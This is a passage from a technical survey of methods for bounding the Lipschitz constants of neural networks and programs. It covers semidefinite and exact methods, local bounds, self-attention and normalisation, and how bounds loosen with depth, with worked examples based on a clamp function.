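EP-LipSDP rewrites LipSDP as an eigenvalue problem with the same optimal bound, which solvers can find using much less memory. The last three methods are variants of ECLipsE-Fast with different formulas for the multipliers. For example, ECLipsE-GC uses the row sums of a matrix to bound its eigenvalues. The two columns describe different networks, so the lower numbers on the right do not mean that bounds improve with depth.

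At 100 layers, ECLipsE came within 5% of EP-LipSDP on this measure, while the formula-based variants were 29% to 101% above EP-LipSDP. At 5,000 layers, only the formula-based variants finished. Wang and colleagues also tried a single semidefinite program for the whole feedback system, with every layer written out, both directly and with chordal sparsity. The two versions gave identical gains up to 60 layers, and both ran out of memory at 80 layers, or only 4,000 neurons.

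In the spacecraft docking example, the single program certified a gain of 1.15, while the best Lipschitz bound led to a bound of 1.79 on the gain. Both calculations describe the neurons by the same slope constraints, but the second reduces the network to one number before considering how it interacts with the spacecraft. Even a perfect Lipschitz constant would have this limitation.

Kuang and colleagues give Lipschitz bounds for a smaller network, which has two hidden layers of 100 neurons and recognises handwritten digits in 28-by-28 images from the MNIST dataset. The product bound was 26.78. ECLipsE lowered it to 17.88, which gives a certified radius about 50% larger for the same margin. ECLipsE took 4 minutes and 46 seconds, and Kuang and colleagues expected LipSDP to take several times longer. They used their own implementation of ECLipsE with a very strict error tolerance, which may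 account for some of its running time.

Xu and Sivaranjani's *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) extends the method to networks in which each neuron has its own range of possible slopes. This extension is useful mainly for bounds near a given input. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* can also bound how much selected inputs affect selected outputs.

### Cheaper improvements to the product bound

The product bound is loose partly because it depends on how the weights are scaled. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 1,000 and dividing its outgoing weights by 1,000 leaves a ReLU network's output unchanged. But doing this to one neuron of the clamp raises the product bound from 2 to about 1,000. LipSDP-Neuron still gives 1 because each neuron has its own multiplier, which can offset the rescaling. LipSDP-Layer can't adjust for a single neuron this way because it uses one multiplier for the whole layer.

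A verifier can also use rescaling to lower the product bound. On the MNIST network, Kuang and colleagues searched for the best factor for each neuron and reduced the bound from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds. That is 54% of the improvement that ECLipsE achieved, in about a tenth of the time. They report that rescaling closes almost the whole gap for some other networks, such as those trained with optimisers that adapt the step size for each weight. Rescaling doesn't help with the clamp, where the equal weights are already the best choice and the bound stays at 2.

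Another inexpensive method splits each ReLU into a linear part and a remainder. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) describes this technique, called loop transformation, as a middle way between the product bound and LipSDP. The ReLU equals t/2 + |t|/2, and the second term has Lipschitz constant 1/2. For one hidden layer, adding the bounds for the two parts gives

½‖W₂W₁‖ + ½‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖.

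The first term multiplies the matrices before taking the norm, so it accounts for their directions. For the clamp, W₂W₁ = 0 and the bound is 0 + ½ · 2 = 1, which is exact. The formula never exceeds the product bound, because ‖W₂W₁‖ is at most ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖.

Different bounds can give very different results even for a simple function. *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) tests several bounds on networks that approximate x², with known Lipschitz constants. One of the bounds is exact for some of these networks. When the same approximations are built from a different representation of their basic component, that bound grows linearly with the number of layers, while all the others grow exponentially.

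### Paying more for a tighter bound

Polynomial optimisation uses more computation than LipSDP to get closer to the true constant. It treats the slope of each neuron as an unknown number between 0 and 1. The slope of the clamp is then s₁ − s₂, whose largest absolute value is 1. With more layers, the unknown slopes multiply each other, so the network's slope becomes a polynomial of higher degree. Latorre and colleagues applied this approach to networks in 2020. According to Kuang and colleagues, Latorre's group wrote the problem as a quadratic program that is NP-hard to solve exactly and relaxed it to a semidefinite program.

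Relaxations of this kind form a sequence. Each level uses products of more unknowns than the one before and gives a bound at least as tight, but for n neurons the number of products at level k grows roughly as n^k. With 200 neurons, there are about 20,000 products of two different unknowns and 1.3 million products of three. The method is more practical when the layers are sparsely connected, because many of these products are then unnecessary. For a large, densely connected network, LipSDP or ECLipsE is usually more realistic.

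### Biases and neurons that never activate

LipSDP's matrix contains the weights but not the biases, the fixed numbers that each layer adds, so its bound must hold for every choice of biases. The expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always 0, but it has the same weights as the clamp, so LipSDP again returns 1. ECLipsE and polynomial optimisation over all slopes from 0 to 1 have the same limitation.

The loss can grow with the width of a layer. Kuang and colleagues construct a network whose hidden layer consists of many such pairs. With 100 neurons, or 50 pairs, the product bound is 100 and LipSDP's is 50. If all the biases are equal, the pairs cancel and the true constant is 0. The true constant is 50 if the two neurons in each pair have biases 1 and −1, because every pair then reaches its steepest slope on the same interval. LipSDP's bound is exact in this second case, so no smaller bound could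 be valid for both networks.

The order of the layers can also make a steep slope impossible. Another example from Kuang and colleagues computes y = ReLU(1000x) and then z = ReLU(−1000y). Since y is never negative, the second ReLU never receives a positive number, and z is always 0. The product bound is 1,000,000. LipSDP gives no smaller bound, because its constraints would also hold if both neurons had slope 1 everywhere, in which case z would be −1,000,000x.

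A verifier given the range of y could discard the second neuron and prove that the constant is 0. Over all inputs, however, most neurons in a typical network can receive both positive and negative numbers of any size, so their ranges exclude very little. Ranges exclude much more when the input is confined to a small region.

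## Bounding the Lipschitz constant near a given input

A ReLU has slope 1 throughout a region if its input stays positive there, and slope 0 if its input stays negative. Only the remaining neurons can change the network's slope within the region. There are usually few such neurons when the region is small, so the local Lipschitz constant can be far below the global one.

The clamp, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), has global constant 1. Between 1.5 and 2.5 both of its ReLUs receive positive numbers, so its slope is 1 − 1 = 0 and its local constant is 0. Between 0.5 and 1.5 only the ReLU of x − 1 can switch. The slope is 1 below x = 1 and 0 above it, so the local constant is 1.

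A margin certificate can use a local bound, but only inside the region where the bound holds. For a network with one output and a fixed threshold, the certified radius is the smaller of r and margin/L, where L is a Lipschitz bound within distance r of the input. For the network that approximates the step with slope one million, the global constant gave a certified radius of only 0.5 divided by a million at x = 5. The output is constant within distance 4.9 of x = 5, so L is 0 there and the certified radius is 4.9. A region of radius 5.1 would contain the steep ramp, and L would again be one million. It therefore helps to try several values of r and keep the largest certified radius.

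### The Clarke Jacobian

For a function with several inputs and outputs, the slope at a point is a matrix called the Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes as input j changes. A ReLU network has no ordinary Jacobian at a kink, where some neuron's input is exactly 0 and the slope changes abruptly.

The Clarke Jacobian, which Frank Clarke introduced in 1975, is a set of matrices that is defined even at kinks. At a point x, it contains every limit of ordinary Jacobians along a sequence of points approaching x, and all weighted averages of those limits. Such sequences always exist because a Lipschitz function has an ordinary Jacobian almost everywhere. For the ReLU at 0, the limits are 0 and 1, so the Clarke Jacobian is the interval from 0 to 1. The clamp has the same interval at each of its kinks, x = 0 and x = 1. For |x| at 0, the interval runs from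 −1 to 1. Away from kinks, the set contains only the ordinary Jacobian.

Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, proved that the local constant over an open region X is the largest norm of any matrix in these sets:

L = sup ‖G‖, over all x in X and all G in the Clarke Jacobian at x.

This holds because the change in output along the straight line from u to v can't exceed the steepest slope on that line times its length. The line has to stay inside the region X, so X must be convex. Nazarov and colleagues found that the published theorem omitted this assumption. The decomposition theorem for programs omitted it too, and the step function restricted to |x| > 1 is a counterexample to both. The omission doesn't affect the usual applications, because balls and boxes around an input are convex.

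Software normally computes Jacobians by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule layer by layer and can give a wrong answer at a kink. Jordan and Dimakis give the example 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which always equals x and so has slope 1. The PyTorch library sets the slope of the ReLU at 0 to 0, so it returns 2 at x = 0. The error occurs because two neurons have their kinks at the same input. Jordan and Dimakis define a condition called general position, which rules out such coincidences for a network with one input. If a network satisfies this condition and the chain rule may use any slope from 0 to 1 at a kink, the set of possible results is exactly the Clarke Jacobian. Almost every choice of weights satisfies the condition. The clamp also satisfies it, since its kinks are at different inputs.

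### Exact computation

LipMIP, the method of Jordan and Dimakis, finds the largest norm by mixed-integer programming, which optimises a linear function under linear constraints when some variables have to be whole numbers. Each neuron gets a variable a that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. For the clamp between 0.5 and 1.5, the number v = x − 1 that enters one of the ReLUs lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Two inequalities tie a to v:

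v ≤ 0.5a and v ≥ −0.5(1 − a).

The constraints force v to be at least 0 when a = 1 and at most 0 when a = 0. The other ReLU is always on, so the slope is 1 − a, and the solver finds the maximum, 1, at a = 0. In deeper networks the program also has to multiply these on-off variables by the slopes of later layers. It can express these products as linear inequalities too, provided every quantity involved has a known lower and upper limit, which is why the method needs a bounded region.

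The running time can grow exponentially, and Jordan and Dimakis show that approximating the constant doesn't avoid this. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network. Their result covers the maximum norm and the sum norm. Fast methods can still return valid upper bounds, but none can guarantee close bounds on every network. One such method, LipLP, lets each a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program.

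Jordan and Dimakis used the exact constant to measure the error of other methods on two sets of networks. Networks in the first set had 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 20 neurons, and distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. For these, the region extended 0.1 from an image in the maximum norm. Networks in the second set had 10 inputs and hidden layers of 20, 30 and 20 neurons, and were trained on synthetic data. For these, the region was the whole unit cube.

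| Method | Result | Error, digits | Time, digits | Error, synthetic | Time, synthetic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LipMIP | exact | 0% | 69 s | 0% | 39 s |
| LipLP | upper bound | +39% | 0.2 s | +362% | 0.03 s |
| Fast-Lip | upper bound | +63% | 0.002 s | +388% | 0.001 s |
| LipSDP | upper bound | +114% | 21 s | +39% | 2.7 s |
| Product bound | upper bound | +213% | under 0.001 s | +997% | under 0.001 s |
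| CLEVER | estimate | −37% | 21 s | +28% | 1.8 s |
| Random sampling | lower bound | −42% | 0.3 s | −33% | 0.3 s |

LipSDP is at a disadvantage here because it bounds the global constant and works in the Euclidean norm, but it still gave the tightest upper bound on the synthetic networks. The size of the region probably explains this. Few neurons have a fixed slope over a whole cube, so methods that rely on local information gain little from it. The order reversed when the region was around a single image.

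### What sampled slopes can't prove

CLEVER samples slopes at random inputs and uses the statistics of extreme values to estimate the steepest slope. In the table, its estimate was 37% too low on one set of networks and 28% too high on the other, so it is neither a lower nor an upper bound. An estimate 37% too low makes the supposedly certified radius 59% too large, and an attacker may find a successful change within that radius.

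Plain sampling normally gives a lower bound on the constant, since the constant is at least as large as any slope that occurs. This can fail at a kink. At 0 in the example above, backpropagation returns a slope of 2, although the function's constant is 1. Random real numbers almost never hit a kink, but a hand-picked input such as 0 can.

Sampling can handle deeper networks. On untrained networks with 64 neurons per hidden layer, and with a 60-second time limit, Nazarov and colleagues could run LipMIP on up to three hidden layers, LipSDP on up to nine, and their own sampling method on up to eleven.

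### Bounding the Jacobian from the output backwards

Between the exact method and the product bound are methods that put a lower and an upper limit on each entry of the Jacobian. For a network with two hidden layers the Jacobian is

W₃S₂W₂S₁W₁,

where the W's are the weight matrices and each S is a diagonal matrix of ReLU slopes. The weights are known, so all the uncertainty is in the S's. A verifier first finds the range of numbers that can enter each ReLU. If the range doesn't include 0, the slope is known, and otherwise it may be anything from 0 to 1.

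With one hidden layer, each entry of the Jacobian is the sum, over the neurons, of the neuron's slope times its incoming and outgoing weights. The upper limit uses the largest possible slope where the product of the weights is positive and the smallest where it is negative. For the clamp on inputs between 0.5 and 1.5, one term is 1 and the other is between −1 and 0, so the slope lies between 0 and 1, and these bounds are exact.

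More layers make the problem harder, because the bounds for one layer become uncertain factors in the next. Fast-Lip carries the bounds through layer by layer and, according to *RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018), gives useful robustness certificates only for networks with fewer than four layers. The RecurJac method uses the bounds it has already found to remove some of the uncertainty. If a neuron's slope is uncertain but everything that multiplies it is known to be positive, the total is largest when the slope is 1, so the method can fix it at 1 when computing the upper bound. It then merges the fixed neurons into the neighbouring weight matrix, which leaves the same problem for a shallower network, and repeats the step. This multiplies the computation by at most the number of layers. In the paper's experiments, the resulting local bounds were up to a hundred times smaller than those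 of the best method without the recursion.

Limits on individual entries can also be used to prove properties that a single Lipschitz constant can't. If an entry's range contains only positive numbers, the output rises with the corresponding input everywhere in the region. If any entry's range excludes 0, the region contains no point where the function is flat in every direction.

RecurJac still falls back on plain ranges when the factor multiplying an uncertain slope can have either sign. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) replaces those ranges with linear bounds. Let j be a factor between −1 and 3, and s a slope between 0 and 1. A plain range gives an upper bound of 3 on j · s, whatever the value of j. The linear upper bound is 3(j + 1)/4, which equals 3 when j is 3 but only 0.75 when j is 0. Because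 this bound depends on j, the method can substitute what it knows about j from the other layers, which gives opposing effects a chance to cancel.

It can tighten the result by branch and bound, which splits the problem on whether a chosen neuron is on or off. For example, the function clamp(x) + clamp(x − 2), for x between −1 and 4, rises from 0 to 1, stays level, and rises again from 2 to 3, so its constant is 1. Its four ReLUs contribute slopes of +1, −1, +1 and −1 when they are on, and all four are uncertain, so simple ranges allow a total slope of 2. Branch and bound can split on the ReLU of x − 1. If it is off, x is at most 1 and the ReLUs of the shifted clamp are off as well, so the slope is at most 1. If it is on, both ReLUs of the unshifted clamp are on and cancel, so the slope is again at most 1, and this single split gives the exact constant.

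Each further split can double the number of cases, so the user chooses how much time to spend. Shi and colleagues report bounds comparable to those of exact methods on tiny networks and tighter than those of earlier approximate methods on larger ones. Their method also scaled to convolutional networks (the standard design for images) that earlier work on local constants could not handle.

### Semidefinite bounds for a region

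The methods above work best in the maximum norm. For the Euclidean norm, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* adds local information to ECLipsE, which passes a matrix from layer to layer instead of solving one large semidefinite program. Before processing each layer, it evaluates the network at the centre of the region and uses the matrix from the previous layers to bound how fast each neuron's input can change. If a neuron's input is c at the centre and has Lipschitz bound L, it stays between c − Lr and c + Lr throughout a region of radius r. This range often fixes the neuron's slope.

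At x = 2, the clamp's two ReLUs receive 2 and 1. Both inputs change as fast as x, so within 0.5 of x = 2 they range from 1.5 to 2.5 and from 0.5 to 1.5. Both ranges are positive, so both slopes are 1. The method treats a layer with fixed slopes as linear and multiplies the matrices on either side of it. For the clamp, the product is 0, which is the true local Lipschitz constant. A theorem in the paper shows that narrowing the slope ranges never increases the best bound from the full semidefinite program.

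The gain depends on the size of the region. On a random network with 30 layers of 128 neurons, the product bound was about 3 × 10^10, while the slope at the centre of the region had norm 0.0015. These networks used the leaky ReLU, which has slope 0.01 instead of 0 for negative inputs. The norm of the slope at the centre is a lower bound on the local constant, so it limits how far any upper bound can be tightened. As the radius shrank from 5 to 1/3125, the most accurate variant's bound fell by many orders of magnitude, with a sharp drop at radius 1/25, and came close to this lower bound. In a region of radius 1, on a network with 40 layers of 100 neurons, the local bound was more than 10^7 times smaller than LipSDP's. LipSDP had to split that network into pieces of ten layers and multiply the results, which accounts for part of the difference.

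The method works best on random networks that are nearly flat around the chosen point. The improvement was smaller for a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, trained to have small slopes. Its average certified radius was 6.14 times that from the product bound.

Another weakness of semidefinite bounds is that the user can't normally tell whether they are exact. In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) derive a test that, when it succeeds, confirms the bound is exact. The test comes from the dual problem, a companion optimisation problem. Their semidefinite programs are too large to solve for networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so they first build a smaller network that behaves identically near the chosen input. This is easy to do by hand for the clamp near x = 2. Both ReLUs are on there, so the network is x − (x − 1), which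 is the constant 1.

### Local slopes of programs

Programs have local constants too. The step has constant 0 on any interval that avoids its guard boundary at 0, and no constant on an interval with 0 inside it. Laurel and colleagues (2022) bound Clarke Jacobians by abstract interpretation, which runs code on sets of values instead of single values. Their analysis carries a range of values and a range of slopes through every operation, so it applies to both a network and the ordinary code around it.

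For x between 0.5 and 1.5 with slope 1, x − 1 has values between −0.5 and 0.5 and slope 1. Applying the ReLU gives values between 0 and 0.5 and slopes between 0 and 1. ReLU(x) has slope 1 on this interval, so subtracting ReLU(x − 1) from it gives slopes between 0 and 1, and the bound for the clamp is again 1.

One could treat the clamp's branching form the same way. Between 0.5 and 1.5, the guard 0 ≥ x is false and the guard x ≥ 1 may be true or false, so the analysis would combine the slope 0 of the branch that returns 1 with the slope 1 of the branch that returns x. As with Lipschitz matrices, this is sound only if the program is continuous. Laurel and colleagues assume that the function is Lipschitz, so a program with branches would first need a continuity proof of the kind that Chaudhuri and colleagues automated.

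Shi and colleagues note that this work concentrates on changes described by a single number, such as an image's rotation angle. The rotation is ordinary code with its own kinks, and the network takes the rotated image as input. A bound in terms of the angle can be much more useful than one that allows every pixel to change independently, but it doesn't cover an attacker who can alter individual pixels.

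### Self-attention has only local constants

Self-attention is the central layer of transformers, the networks behind current language models. Its input is a list of vectors called tokens, each representing, for example, a piece of a word. For every pair of tokens, the layer applies one learned linear function to the first token and another to the second, and the dot product of the results is the pair's score. The softmax function then turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, where a score s gets a weight proportional to e^s. The output for a token is the average of all the tokens with these weights, transformed by another linear function.

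This layer is difficult to bound because it multiplies tokens by each other to get the scores, and then multiplies the tokens by weights that depend on those same tokens. The slope of a product of inputs can grow without limit, as the slope of x² does. The softmax does not cause the difficulty. Luo and colleagues prove that its Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm is 1/2, correcting a published value of 1.

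In 2021 Kim and colleagues proved that dot-product self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant, and a small example shows why. Suppose each token is a single number, the score of two tokens is their product, and the tokens are 0, a and −a. The token 0 has score 0 with every token, so its weights are all 1/3 and its output is 0. If this token moves to a small number h, its weights shift towards a, and its output becomes approximately h(1 + 2a²)/3. The slope is 67 for a = 10 and 6,667 for a = 100, and no constant bounds it for every a. With a = 10, moving the token from 0 to 0.1 moves its output from 0 to about 5.8. If the tokens can't exceed a fixed size R, the Lipschitz constant is finite, but in this example it grows with the square of R.

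The number of tokens also matters, because one token can influence the outputs of all the others. For example, with 1,000 tokens equal to 2.63 and one equal to 5.26, each of the 1,000 puts about half its weight on the large token. When the large token moves slightly, each of their outputs moves about 2.2 times as far. The Euclidean norm of the change in 1,000 outputs that move equally is √1000 times that of one output, so the slope of the whole layer is at least 70.

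This growth can't continue indefinitely when R is fixed. In the example with one number per token, all the scores lie between −R² and R², so no token can receive a weight above e^(2R²)/n from any other, where n is the number of tokens. With R = 2 and a million tokens, that limit is about 0.003. Castin and colleagues (2024) proved more generally that, for tokens in a bounded region, the constant grows at most in proportion to √n. This rate is accurate for moderate lengths. For very long inputs, they give a bound that doesn't depend on n.

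### Normalisation near zero variance

Transformers usually contain layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a token's entries and divides by their standard deviation. If the entries are a and −a, the result is (1, −1) for every positive a and (−1, 1) for every negative a. The output therefore jumps at a = 0, much as the step does, and is undefined there because the standard deviation is 0.

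Implementations add a small number ε to the variance before taking the square root. The first entry becomes a/√(a² + ε), which is continuous but has slope 1/√ε at a = 0. With the common choice ε = 10^−5, this slope is about 316. For tokens with at least three entries, the local slope is exactly 1/√(variance + ε), leaving aside the layer's learned scaling, so it is large only when the entries are nearly equal. Batch normalisation, common in image networks, avoids the problem after training because it then divides by fixed numbers and is a linear map plus a constant.

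Layer normalisation also limits the size of its output. Before learned scaling, a normalised token with 768 entries has Euclidean length at most √768, or about 27.7. Many transformers normalise tokens just before attention, so the attention layer's inputs are bounded and its Lipschitz constant on them is finite. However, a global bound has to allow the factor of 316 at every normalisation. Twelve normalisations in a row can multiply a product bound by up to 10^30, before counting any weights or attention. If a verifier can show that the variance of every token stays above 1 throughout the region of interest, their combined factor is at most 1.

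## How the bounds loosen as networks get deeper

For a single clamp, the product bound is 2 and the true Lipschitz constant is 1. An overestimate by a factor of 2 matters little by itself, but the bounds for successive layers are multiplied together, so their errors multiply too.

### Repeating the clamp

Clamping a number to the interval [0, 1] k times gives the same result as clamping it once, because the first clamp already puts it in the interval. The k-fold network therefore has Lipschitz constant 1, but its product bound is 2^k. Merging neighbouring weight matrices doesn't tighten this bound. Between one clamp and the next, the network subtracts one number from another and outputs the difference twice, so both rows of the merged matrix are (1, −1). The norm of this matrix is 2, the same as the product of the two norms it replaces.

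At k = 20 the bound is 1,048,576. If a system answers "yes" when the output is above 0.5, then at x = 0.9 the answer stays "yes" for any change in x smaller than 0.4. The certified radius is only 0.4/1,048,576, or about 0.0000004.

LipSDP finds the exact constant, 1, for this chain, but its bound is loose for a slightly different one because it ignores biases. The function clamp(x) + clamp(x − 2) has constant 1, since its two rises happen in different places. Without the shift of 2 it would be 2 · clamp(x), which has constant 2, so LipSDP has to return 2 for both. When clamp(x) + clamp(x − 2) is applied ten times, the constant is still 1, because the slope never exceeds 1 and inputs between 0 and 1 come out unchanged. LipSDP gives 2^10 = 1,024, and the product bound is 4^10, again about a million. No method that ignores biases can give a bound below 1,024, because the chain without the shifts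 has that slope just above 0.

Kuang and colleagues likewise conclude that, for semidefinite methods in general, the slack from ignoring biases can grow exponentially with depth. Interval bounds can also widen from layer to layer because they don't record how values vary together.

### Random layers

The clamp is a contrived case. A network with random weights is more typical, since training usually starts from one. If a layer has n inputs and n outputs, and its weights are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 2/n, the norm of its weight matrix is close to 2√2, or about 2.83, for large n. Ten such layers, each followed by ReLUs, have a product bound of about (2√2)^10 = 2^15 = 32,768.

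By comparison, a small input change Δx in a fixed direction keeps the same average squared length whether it passes through one layer or ten. Each entry of WΔx has variance 2‖Δx‖²/n, so the squares of the n entries add up to 2‖Δx‖² on average. About half of the neurons are inactive, and their ReLUs remove half of that sum, which leaves an average of ‖Δx‖² after each layer.

The first matrix stretches a change in some direction by a factor of 2.83. But the second matrix is independent of the first, so it is no more likely to stretch the resulting change strongly than a change in any other direction.

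Taking the norm of the product of all the weight matrices ignores the ReLUs and can underestimate the Lipschitz constant, so it is unsound as an upper bound. For the clamp, it gives 0 because W₂W₁ = 0. Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023) show in *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* that the Lipschitz constant of a random network with only three hidden neurons can exceed this norm by any factor. With one hidden layer, half the norm is always a lower bound on the true constant. With two hidden layers, this lower bound can fail too.

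### The true constant of a random network

The Lipschitz constant depends on the worst input and direction, not typical ones, so the ratio of 32,768 to 1 does not measure how loose the bound is. Geuchen and colleagues bounded the true constant for networks with d inputs, L hidden layers of N neurons each, and a single output. The hidden weights have variance 2/N and the output weights variance 1.

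If N is large compared with dL², the constant is at least √d/4 with high probability. The √d arises because the slope at a given input is typically about 1 in size along each of the d axes, and a list of d such slopes has Euclidean length of about √d. For an image with 784 pixels, the steepest direction is about 28 times as steep as a typical one. No better analysis could remove this steepness, because it is a property of the network itself.

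For one hidden layer, they also proved an upper bound proportional to √d, so the Lipschitz constant is known up to a fixed factor. For deeper networks, their upper bound contains the factor (3√2)^L, which is about 1.9 million for ten layers. This left open whether the true constant also grows exponentially with depth.

Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, showed that for wide networks it doesn't. If all biases are 0 and N is at least of order dL⁶ ln(eL), the true constant is within fixed factors of

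√(d · ln(eL)).

Going from 1 to 100 hidden layers raises √ln(eL) from 1 to about 2.4. With random biases, drawn for example from a fixed normal distribution with mean 0, the same lower bound holds and the upper bound is of order √d · (√L + √ln N), so the Lipschitz constant grows at most roughly as the square root of the depth. The product bound still grows by a factor of about 2.83 with every layer, so in these wide networks almost all of its growth with depth is slack.

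Both sets of theorems for deep networks apply only when each layer has many more neurons than the network has inputs. They don't cover the square stack above, whose input and layers are all the same size, so this section leaves open how loose its bound of 32,768 is.

In the maximum norm, Dirksen and colleagues find that the Lipschitz constant of a zero-bias network is of order d · √ln(eL). If each of 784 pixels may change by 0.01, the worst combination of changes can move the output by about 8, ignoring fixed factors and the logarithm. Random increases and decreases of the same size would typically move it by about 0.28.

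### Residual blocks

Many deep networks consist of residual blocks, which add their input x to the output g(x) of a few layers. Luo and colleagues give the rule that the Lipschitz constant of a sum is at most the sum of the constants. Since the identity function has constant 1, a block whose g has constant c has a constant of at most 1 + c. These bounds multiply across blocks, so with c = 0.1, the bound for a hundred blocks is 1.1^100, or about 13,800.

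The bound of 1.1^100 can be exact or far too large. If g(x) = 0.1x, each block multiplies its input by 1.1, so the network's Lipschitz constant is 1.1^100. If g(x) = −0.1x, each block multiplies its input by 0.9, so the constant is 0.9^100, or about 0.000027. The rule gives the same bound in both cases because it uses the size of g's slope but ignores its sign.

Depth is less of a problem when each block changes its input only slightly. A hundred blocks with c = 0.01 have a Lipschitz bound of 1.01^100, about 2.7.

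### Measurements on trained networks

Training changes the weights, so theorems about random networks no longer apply, and the exact constant of a large network is infeasible to compute. But one can measure the gap between an upper bound and a lower bound, the largest gradient found at some set of inputs. Khromov and Singh (2023) measured this gap systematically in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, using the product bound as the upper bound.

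Their smallest example is a classifier of points in the plane, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The largest gradient at its 45 training points was 135.8, and the product bound was 389.1. With only two inputs, they could also sample the whole domain densely. The largest gradient at a million sampled points was 144.2. The training-point maximum was about 6% lower than this, while the product bound was 2.7 times as high. The largest gradients were near the boundaries between classes, where there were also training points.

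One experiment tested the effect of depth on networks with one to five hidden layers of 64 neurons, trained on MNIST1D, a small dataset of signals with 40 values each. The fitted trends imply that going from two hidden layers to five multiplied the product bound by about 21 and the largest gradient by about 6. Before training, the same change in depth raised the bound by about a third, while the largest gradient fell by a factor of about ten. The gap between the bound and the largest gradient therefore widened with depth both before and after training.

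Width has a less regular effect than depth. In a network with one hidden layer of 256 neurons, training multiplied the product bound by 66 and the largest gradient by 63, so nearly all of the bound's increase reflected a real increase in steepness. With 65,536 neurons the factors were 10 and 40, so the bound became tighter relative to the gradient. Khromov and Singh also varied the width of a five-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The largest gradient was 148 at the smallest width they tested, 756 at twice that width, and 106 at eight times that width. It peaked near the width at which the network has as many parameters as there are training images.

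The largest gap was in ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. Its product bound was about 10^27 before training. During training, the ratio of the bound to the largest gradient found across 200,000 images reached about 10^40. An average slack factor of 6.3 per layer would produce that ratio, since 6.3^50 is about 10^40. The bound was still rising late in training. The fitted trends imply that between epochs (passes through the training data) 60 and 90, the bound rose 19-fold and the largest gradient rose about 22%.

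That 10^40 gap may not all be slack, because the true constant could be far above the largest sampled gradient. Khromov and Singh looked for steeper inputs on ResNet18, a smaller network in the same family. They averaged the 1,000 images with the largest gradients in pairs and found that gradients at the averaged images were less than twice as large. This is decent evidence about inputs that resemble photographs, but weak evidence about the rest of the 150,528-dimensional input space, since a million samples cover almost none of it.

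More recent measurements have a similar limitation. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* compares its bounds with the slope at a single input, which is a weak lower bound on the global constant. On the digit classifier of Kuang and colleagues, ECLipsE's smaller bound proves that the product bound is loose, but not how loose ECLipsE's own bound is. Measuring that requires the exact Lipschitz constant, and exact methods work only on small networks, such as those on which Jordan and Dimakis tested LipSDP. The growth of semidefinite slack with depth is therefore mostly unmeasured in large trained networks. Kuang and colleagues cite a 2026 method by Biertümpfel, Hu and Seiler that reduces the slack by wrapping an exponential-time algorithm around the semidefinite program.

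### Loose bounds and steep functions

A bound of a million can mean that the bound is loose or that the function is steep. Consider the hat function, which equals 2x up to x = 0.5 and 2 − 2x after that. Its Lipschitz constant is 2. Applying it twice gives a zigzag with slopes of 4 and −4 between 0 and 1, and applying it 20 times gives slopes of ±2^20, or about a million. Multiplying twenty factors of 2 gives the exact constant here, whereas for twenty clamps the same product bounds a function whose constant is 1. A better analysis can tighten the bound for the clamps, but the bound for the hat functions is already exact, so lowering it requires a different function, for instance one obtained by training the network differently.

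Adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to change a classifier's answer, are direct evidence of steepness. Rearranging the margin certificate gives

L ≥ margin / (√2 · r)

whenever a change of length r is enough to overturn the answer. If the margin is 2 and an attack succeeds at distance 0.1, then L is at least 14.1, and no sound bound can be lower. When Khromov and Singh attacked their CIFAR-10 networks with changes of length at most 0.5, they found a case where the list of scores moved 601 times as far as the image. A change of length 0.5 amounts to less than 0.01 per value if it is spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values. Ordinary networks really are steep in some directions, even when their product bounds are also far too high.

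Attacks also indicate roughly how much a better bound could help. For Tsuzuku and colleagues' ordinarily trained classifier, the median successful attack had length 0.97, so no analysis of that network could have raised the median certified radius above 0.97.

A large Lipschitz constant doesn't by itself make a classifier fragile. Doubling every score doubles both the constant and the margin, so the certified radius stays the same. Cross-entropy, the usual training objective for classifiers, rewards larger scores. This might explain some of the growth in gradients during training, but it can't explain all of it, because Khromov and Singh saw similar growth with squared error.

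The training data can also make a network actually steep. Bubeck and Sellke proved that a model that fits noisy training data exactly must have a large Lipschitz constant unless it has many more parameters than data points. Geuchen and colleagues point out that the theorem gives only a lower bound, so it doesn't show that very large networks are robust. It also doesn't apply when the fit is approximate.

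Sometimes the same layers are flat or steep depending on what comes before them. Kuang and colleagues describe a construction of which the following is one case:

z = 1,000,000 · ReLU(1 − ReLU(y − 2)).

The output z is constant while y is below 2, falls with slope one million as y goes from 2 to 3, and stays at 0 after that. If y is the output of a clamp, it never exceeds 1, so the network's Lipschitz constant is 0. If y is three times the output of a clamp, the constant is three million. To tell a loose bound from a steep function, a verifier has to compute which values the earlier layers can produce, which is itself hard in a deep network.

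### Loops that multiply sensitivities

The same accumulation happens in programs, with loop iterations in place of layers. Suppose that a loop runs the following body a hundred times:

y := 0.1 · x; x := x − y

Each iteration multiplies x by 0.9. The Lipschitz matrices of Chaudhuri and colleagues don't record signs, so the bound is 1 + 0.1 for each iteration and 1.1^100 for the whole loop, the same 13,800 as for the residual blocks. If the body is instead written as the single assignment x := 0.9 · x, the matrix entry is 0.9, which the loop rule rounds up to 1, so the bound for the whole loop is 1.

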